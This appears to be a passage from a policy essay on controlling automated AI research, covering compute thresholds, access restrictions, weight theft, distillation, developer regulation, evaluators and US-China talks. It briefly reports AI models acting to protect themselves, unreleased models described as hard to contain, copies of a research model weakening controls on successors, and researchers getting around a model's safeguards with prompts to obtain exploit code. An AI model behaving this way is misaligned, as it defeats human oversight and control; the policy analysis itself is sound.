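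The catch-up rate is the most relevant to a threshold, since someone evading a ban only has to match a model that already exists. But a ban would probably lower the rate. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Gundlach and colleagues' findings also suggest that small clusters benefit less from new algorithms. The researchers estimate that a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold at around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, so it is risky to assume that the rates measured on large models hold for clusters as small as 16 chips.

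A ban on algorithm research might also miss much of the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement in efficiency may come from better training data. If so, regulators would have to restrict work on data too, or keep lowering the threshold until it covered universities and small companies.

### Why a trained model is hard to contain

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000, while a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

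This makes it easier to prevent a dangerous model than to contain one. Before the model exists, inspectors can look for a large cluster that has to run for weeks or months. Afterwards, anyone with a copy could run it on a small cluster at any time, and the developer could never prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. Barnett argues that governments would then have to move even small clusters into monitored facilities. Inspectors there would have to recognise forbidden work or ensure that the chips ran only approved models.

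A model that can do AI research is especially hard to contain because it can weaken the controls on its successors. If one copy needs 20 chips, the 10,000 chips that trained the model could run 500 copies. Those copies might look for ways to train the next model with less compute, and if they succeeded, the training threshold would become less effective sooner.

Someone who obtained a single copy of the model, through theft or an open release, could do much less. With 40 chips, they could run the model on 20 and use the other 20 for experiments. Even this small operation might find useful methods if labour can replace compute, but otherwise the model would soon produce more ideas than 20 chips could test.

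Barnett therefore thinks governments should stop such models from being trained at all. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set their limit low, which would also ban some models that would have been harmless. A government could avoid banning harmless models by waiting until tests showed that a model could automate AI research, but it would then have to contain a dangerous model that already existed.

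## Access to frontier models as a chokepoint

Controlling access to frontier models is another possible substitute for a missing chokepoint. A model that can do AI research is hard to contain once copies spread, but while its developer holds the only copies, everyone else has to get access from the developer. If only the best models can do the research, whoever grants that access decides who can do it.

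Access to a model is easier to take back than hardware. A government can't recall chips that a company has already exported, but a developer can close a customer's account within minutes. Until then, the developer can monitor what the customer asks the model to do. Access controls would also close a gap in chip limits, which is that a group can rent a model over the internet and keep all its own chips for experiments.

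Restricting access to frontier models can control automated AI research only if weaker models can't do that research. This is already doubtful for partial automation, because Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's best model, can do useful safety research. Nobody can test it yet for full automation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 judged in June that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. When a model that can replace them appears, controlling access to it will probably matter most in the first months, while only one or two companies have anything as good.

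### What a developer can withdraw

Developers offer their models in several ways, and each leaves them a different amount of control.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | Everything, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer invites | Any partner's access, or the whole programme |
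| Vetted customers | Anyone who passes a check on identity and purpose | Individual accounts, or extra abilities such as advanced cyber work |
| Public interface | Anyone with an account | Accounts, particular kinds of request, or the whole model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

A developer that keeps the weights private can't withdraw what customers have already learned. A customer who got a better training method from a model in May still has it after losing the account in June, but can't ask the model for the next improvement. If the weights are open, the customer can keep asking indefinitely, and Barnett classes the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

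Some people in the industry think the top companies should keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. A drug company might then buy an analysis of a molecule without being able to ask the model to write training software.

### The restricted releases of 2026

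Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release to the public because they were so good at finding flaws in software. It gave the earliest, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations that defend important software use the models to find and fix flaws. Fist and colleagues cite Glasswing as a way for defenders to repair software before attackers have the same abilities.

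OpenAI also restricted cyber abilities. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit full access to a small group of testers. In November it offered another model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that this model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

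The US government became involved on 2 June, when an executive order set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. By the end of the month the process looked less voluntary. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration approved. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default.

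The government had used a harsher method on Anthropic two weeks earlier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days.

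The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic's tests are right, this was a case of foreign availability, and refusing Fable 5 to foreigners gave little protection against the technique.

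Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though with more false alarms in routine coding. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

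The suspension is the best evidence so far that access can work as a chokepoint. One letter cut off customers around the world from a model within hours, which no export control on chips could do. The suspension also shows that the method can be crude, since American customers lost the model too, even though the directive named foreign nationals.

### Anthropic's restriction on AI research

These restrictions all concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic appears to be the only large developer that has also announced a filter against outside use of its models for frontier AI research. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic says the filter avoids helping the developers "most willing to violate these terms". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes that the company kept the filter after the backlash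 in June. Fable 5.1 also has the filter.

The filter on AI research is much narrower than the one on biology. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards stop a large fraction of biology questions that could have harmful uses, and it doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research. But customers have fewer ways around the AI research filter. Organisations that pass a cyber or life sciences check can use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in those fields, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes no equivalent check for AI researchers.

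Anthropic says the filter is for safety. Zvi thinks the motive may be partly competitive and considers that legitimate too. The motive still matters to a government that wants to rely on the filter, because a company that restricts its rivals partly for commercial reasons may relax the restriction when it needs customers.

One company's filter also does little if another company sells comparable help. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November. A customer whom Anthropic refused could try the other two, much as Soviet buyers did when one CoCom member turned them down. To stop refused customers from buying elsewhere, the leading developers would have to adopt similar filters or a government would have to require them.

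### Open weights, copying and theft

Even an agreement among all the leading developers would leave other ways to get the capability.

The most predictable way around a block on access to frontier models is to wait for an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, measured by the time between a closed model first reaching a score on its combined index of benchmarks and an open one matching it. Open models could be further behind at AI research, because benchmarks mostly test short tasks with clear answers, and a developer can tune a model to do well on them.

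Someone can also copy a strong model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training a weaker "student" model on the answers. This requires access to the model but not its weights, so a developer can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. Fable's filters check for distillation, including attempts to extract the summaries of its reasoning. Fist and colleagues want several federal agencies and Congress to help companies counter distillation by adversaries.

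Nobody has a comparable figure in months for distillation. Outsiders can test a finished student model, but they can't easily tell how much of its ability came from copying rather than from its maker's own work. Epoch AI's four-month figure for the open-weight lag already includes whatever open-weight developers gained by copying, so the lag might grow if closed developers became better at preventing distillation.

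Theft of the weights could remove the lag. A thief would also get the model without its filters, which the developer runs as separate systems. Anthropic said in June that a sophisticated, well-resourced state attacker "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were making this a priority.

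Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. If a closed model's weights take up about a terabyte, as those of the largest open models do, copying them takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about three months at one megabit a second, which gives security staff far more time to notice. An employee with a portable drive might get around such a limit, so developers also have to control who can reach the servers. Fist and colleagues want defence and intelligence agencies to help write common security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility.

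The risk of theft is better expressed as a probability than as a number of months. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing the weights each month, the chance of a leak is about 19% within four months and about 46% within a year. If an open-weight model will catch up in four months anyway, theft makes a modest difference to how long the restriction lasts. If developers hope to keep a capability to themselves for years, they need much better security.

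### What a few months are worth

The value of a delay depends partly on how fast the leaders are advancing. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Fist and colleagues, citing METR, say the time horizon for software engineering doubles roughly every seven months. In June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, which is closer to other recent estimates.

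If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a model that is *L* months behind can handle tasks 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times shorter than the leader's.

| Lag behind the leader | Leader's advantage if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

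At the faster rate and with a four-month lag, an outsider with an open-weight model can do eight-hour tasks when the leader can do sixteen-hour ones. That lead is useful in a race. But like the old computer limits, it only postpones a hazard that begins at a fixed level of ability, in this case by four months.

Four months can be enough for a defender who is ready to use the time. Glasswing partners can repair flaws the model finds, and the repaired software stays safer after attackers catch up. Automated AI research has no comparable repair. Governments would mainly use the time to write rules or negotiate, which takes longer. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement needed eight months just to agree on a new formula for rating computers.

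The real delay may be longer than the measured one because developers hold back their strongest models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, outsiders are seven months behind. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't distil a model without access to it, so keeping models internal would delay them most, but it would not slow the companies that own the models.

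### The owners as the main users

Access rules restrict customers, but the main users of automated AI research are the developers that own the models. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research, and no customer filter applies to that work. Jeremy Howard raised this objection to Anthropic's filter in June. The same objection applies to the government's 30-day review, which takes place before public release and doesn't stop a developer from using the model for its own research in the meantime.

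Restricting outsiders' access to a model could even increase its owner's lead. Suppose a new model doubles the pace of its owner's research, and nobody else can use anything comparable for four months. In that time, the owner makes as much progress as it would have made in eight months without the model, while its rivals make only four months' worth. If the owner had released the model to everyone at once, its rivals might have made similar gains, but the frontier as a whole might also have moved faster.

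Internal use has its own dangers. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that insiders describe the newest models as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills, most of them anonymously, so it's hard to know how widely their colleagues share this view. But the companies don't dispute the general point, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

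The June directive was a partial exception, because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. A government can therefore use access rules to restrict who uses a model within the company that developed it. But the directive restricted access by nationality, so an American employee could still have used Mythos 5 to help build its successor.

Supporters of access control can reply that outside access still determines how many groups can do automated AI research. Suppose each group has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident that year is about 6% with three groups and about 45% with thirty. A small number of developers would also be easier to inspect and could more easily agree on limits.

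Wide access can also spread one model's faults. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it added to its system card the risk that a model with unwanted goals might undermine research at other well-funded AI developers. If thirty companies rely on the same model to write their training code, the same mistake could appear in all of their code, so their accidents are no longer independent.

This reply is persuasive if the danger comes mostly from the number of groups, but much weaker if it comes from whoever is furthest ahead, since the leader has the strongest models and the most chips to run them on. Three unrestricted leaders might well be more dangerous than thirty followers with last year's models. In that case, access control can supplement rules that bind the developers themselves, but can't replace them.

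### Power, safety research and foreign users

If a company is far ahead of everyone else, the gap between its internal and public models could also let it dominate parts of the economy or gain a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. Fist and colleagues call this speculative but point to earlier monopolies, such as the Dutch East India Company, which killed, enslaved or expelled most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade.

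When a company restricts its possible rivals, its safety arguments also look self-serving. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the hidden version of Anthropic's filter greatly strengthened the claim that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly, according to Goldman. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic didn't trust anybody else to do AI research, according to Futurism. Anthropic addressed the complaint about secrecy by making the filter visible, but not the complaint about monopoly.

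Outsiders also do safety research that developers may not do. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the original filter "anti-science" and "anti-safety". Most outside researchers probably lose little, if Anthropic is right that the filter affects very little traffic. They would lose far more if developers kept models entirely internal. The Amazon researchers could find the hole in Fable 5's safeguards only because they had access to the model, and Anthropic now invites outside security researchers to report other holes. If a model were internal, only outsiders the developer had let in could find such problems.

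Access may also depend on where people live. When the government began to restore access to Mythos 5, American organisations got it first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners. A hospital in France may run the same flawed software as one in Ohio, but would have had to wait for the model that could find the flaws. The delay is a security problem for Americans too, because attackers can use a foreign network to reach an American one.

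Foreign governments also learned in June that Washington could switch off a model their companies relied on, without notice or a detailed explanation. This gives them a reason to pay for their own models or support open-weight ones. Baums made a similar argument about chips, that export controls pushed Chinese companies towards domestic ones. If the governments succeed, open-weight models will lag less far behind the frontier, and any access restriction will gain less time.

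## Whether control must fail without these features

Most controls that worked had several of the five features, and automated AI research has few of them in full. This does not show that a control on the research would fail, because a feature can make control easier without being necessary. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, shows that governments can sometimes control a technology whose civilian value is more than modest. Proving that the features are necessary would require many serious attempts to control technologies without them, all of which failed because the features were missing.

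There are very few historical cases of controls without these features. Suppose there were five, and all five failed. If such controls had a 45% chance of success, five failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so that record wouldn't be enough to confidently rule out a success rate that high. This calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent, but the United States led most of the actual controls, often against the same rivals, so the evidence is even weaker.

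### The nuclear precedent

Scholars don't choose their cases at random either. Many who write about controlling AI turn to nuclear weapons, where the controls are famous partly because they worked fairly well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of the scholars it covers admit that nuclear history is a single case and that nobody can see how it would have gone under other policies.

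States' motives also make the record harder to interpret. If Kemp is right that most states capable of building the bomb never wanted it, supply controls have been credited with restraint that had other causes. This weakens the evidence that the five features are necessary, but also the evidence that controls work at all. A government that wants to restrict automated AI research can expect little restraint of that kind, because the leading developers very much want to do the research.

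Hatz still finds the comparison between AI and nuclear technology useful for purposes that don't require the two to be alike. It can supply concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which one group of strategists adapted from nuclear deterrence and in which states hold back from a bid for superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their data centres. It can also supply warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the American bomb project despite its extreme security, and concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. Finally, the comparison can make bold proposals more credible, because governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s.

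None of these uses supports the pessimist's inference. If nuclear-style inspections wouldn't work on software, that is a reason to drop that proposal, but not much reason to drop the others. However, Hatz's favourable verdict may be partly due to how the review chose its works. The review leaves out writing that discusses the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory in some depth, which probably excludes some critics.

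Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison altogether. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that it has no input that a few countries can withhold, as they can with enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but people already smuggle them, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones.

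Their other argument is that even one crude, old bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while an AI model's strategic value depends on how well it performs. They concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Many people who want to control automated AI research are worried about this possibility.

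Horowitz and Kahn don't conclude that governance will fail. They favor building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for things already widely available. That approach suits most uses of AI but is less convincing for automated research. Airlines gain from following common procedures, while an AI developer racing its competitors might gain more by ignoring them.

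### Features that governments helped to make

Governments partly created some of the five features, even though they look like facts about a technology. Uranium leaves traces regardless of the law, but nuclear operators keep the accounts that inspectors check because safeguards agreements require it. To slow the spread of information about making nuclear weapons, American law from 1946 treated it as secret from the moment it existed, even if someone outside government produced it. Members of the chemical weapons treaty could not properly compare their trade figures until they agreed on what counted as an import.

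The United States also proposed to create a single supplier. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, say Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A government can't create such a feature alone if its rivals have to accept it too.

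Some chances to create these features for AI may soon disappear. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and grades how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to undo | What governments could lose or face |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse foreign inspectors; nobody will punish violations |
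| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train large models across many small clusters; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between the major powers change |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new method needs far less compute; someone develops a dangerous model, or releases one; someone releases a model that can operate and spread without people |

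Three of the four reversible losses are political, while all five in the last row involve knowledge or finished models. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but it can't withdraw a training method that thousands of researchers have read about. The grades are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. Barnett assumes a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and says the same measures would matter less to a government that relied on legal liability or company reports.

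Governments still have the most scope to control chips. Barnett suggests that they discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead, and that they require new chips to work only if their location is verified. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspection. These steps would keep the number of suppliers small and make a hidden cluster harder to assemble.

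They could also make the research easier to recognise. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, concludes from the 1987 missile treaty that governments should work to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. A developer might, for example, keep frontier research and customer services in separate data centres. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry to build a fully verifiable data centre. If nobody trusted such technology, states could switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the use of the chips.

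Civilian value and speed of spread are much harder to change. Governments can't make AI less useful or recall published algorithms. Barnett adds that nobody will know in advance which chip sale or research result will make restraint impossible, and therefore wants governments to act early. That could waste money if the danger never comes, but better chip tracking would help stop smuggling in any case.

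### Rules for a few organisations

A government might also do without a chokepoint by regulating the organisations that do the research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a law would distinguish automated AI research by where it is done.

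They compare developers to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a sound financial product risky overnight. A developer can likewise create danger without releasing anything, for instance if it fails to protect a powerful algorithm or uses a faulty model to monitor its own security. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because what a drug's maker does after it leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous.

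Automated research strengthens their argument. Suppose a law covers only models that take more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and a covered model discovers a much more efficient design. The developer could then train a more capable successor below that threshold, and the law would not cover it. A rule based on the developer's spending would still apply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. This is probably true of the leaders but less so of those catching up. At the lowest of the common estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A $1 billion project whose only cost was compute would therefore cost about $330 million next year and $110 million the year after. The law would also miss foreign developers and thieves. It could still cover most of the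 research that matters as long as the best results require enormous budgets.

Rules for a developer are useful only if someone can check what happens inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. The attack on Hugging Face in July happened long before outsiders would normally have tested the model. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have. The large American developers also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

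The results so far are mixed. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

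Another difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this work. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

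California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models they use internally. Fist and colleagues point out that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Until a law like that passes, developers largely decide what outsiders are told.

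### Pacing and voluntary pauses

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't define "pace", but Fist and colleagues take it to mean the ability to limit the speed of automated research, and they propose deciding beforehand when to use that ability. Governments would specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. The government would encourage a company to move chips and staff to other work only if the company crossed a threshold.

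This arrangement could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Those who think AI will never speed up research dramatically can accept a very high threshold because they expect it never to be reached, while those who fear a sudden acceleration get a plan in advance. Fist and colleagues also favour preparations worth having even if the danger proved small, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

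The threshold would be hard to apply. When Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold, it relied partly on forecasts, and METR's estimate of the speed-up was very uncertain. If a law had used the same threshold, officials would have had to decide whether the company had crossed it while the company held most of the evidence. Barnett's worry about unseen points of no return also applies, because a conditional plan takes effect only once its condition is met, and by then such a point could have passed.

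Scientists have paused research before, even when there was no chokepoint. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to stop certain genetic engineering experiments, and participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards the following year. In January 2012 influenza researchers stopped experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The US government paused its funding for some risky virus research from 2014 to 2017. But AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so officials can't stop their work by withholding grants.

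The AI companies' own restrictions in 2026 show that a developer can act within days, but also that such an action can be narrow. OpenAI's restriction on Astra in August mostly shifted chips to work on other models. Anthropic's rule requires it to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build others. This is stricter in one way, because it applies to every new frontier model, but the company can change the rule.

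Competition also limits how long a voluntary pause can last. If a developer leads by three months and its rivals carry on, it loses about 15% of its lead by pausing for two weeks and all of it by pausing for three months. A company may accept the shorter pause for the sake of safety or its reputation, but it is much less likely to accept the longer one unless its rivals stop too.

### The case against restraint

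Some critics think even an agreement among rivals would do harm. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty would bind the United States but not China, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Chinese government would let its own companies cheat. They say China would gain even before it cheated, because a limit hurts the leader more than a country trying to catch up.

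They think inspectors couldn't prevent this, since the same model can switch from drafting a legal document to helping with a cyberattack within hours. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. In their view the United States should deny chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing to its adversaries, and develop its own AI as quickly as possible.

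The argument is persuasive against an agreement that nobody can check, and against one company stopping alone. Fist and colleagues accept part of it, since one of their criteria is that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. The historical examples are less decisive. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations and did nothing, so Versailles is mainly evidence of weak enforcement. Barnett cites the later strategic arms treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

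Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with the pessimist. They think controls on chips and chipmaking equipment can work if the United States directs them at its rivals. But that policy doesn't restrict American developers. A faster American programme may help if the main danger is that China will get powerful AI first, but it could bring the danger closer if the main danger is that people will lose control of automated research, wherever it happens. Dodge and Hochberg write that AI models are beginning to act to protect themselves, but don't explain how moving faster would make those models safer.

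The US and Chinese governments have started with a much less demanding step than arms control. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither country would give up much of its lead by using such a channel, so the objection that restraint gives an advantage to whoever cheats hardly applies to it.

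Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese state news agency's account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Neither version limits automated research. Fist and colleagues want the two countries to use their dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, but Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
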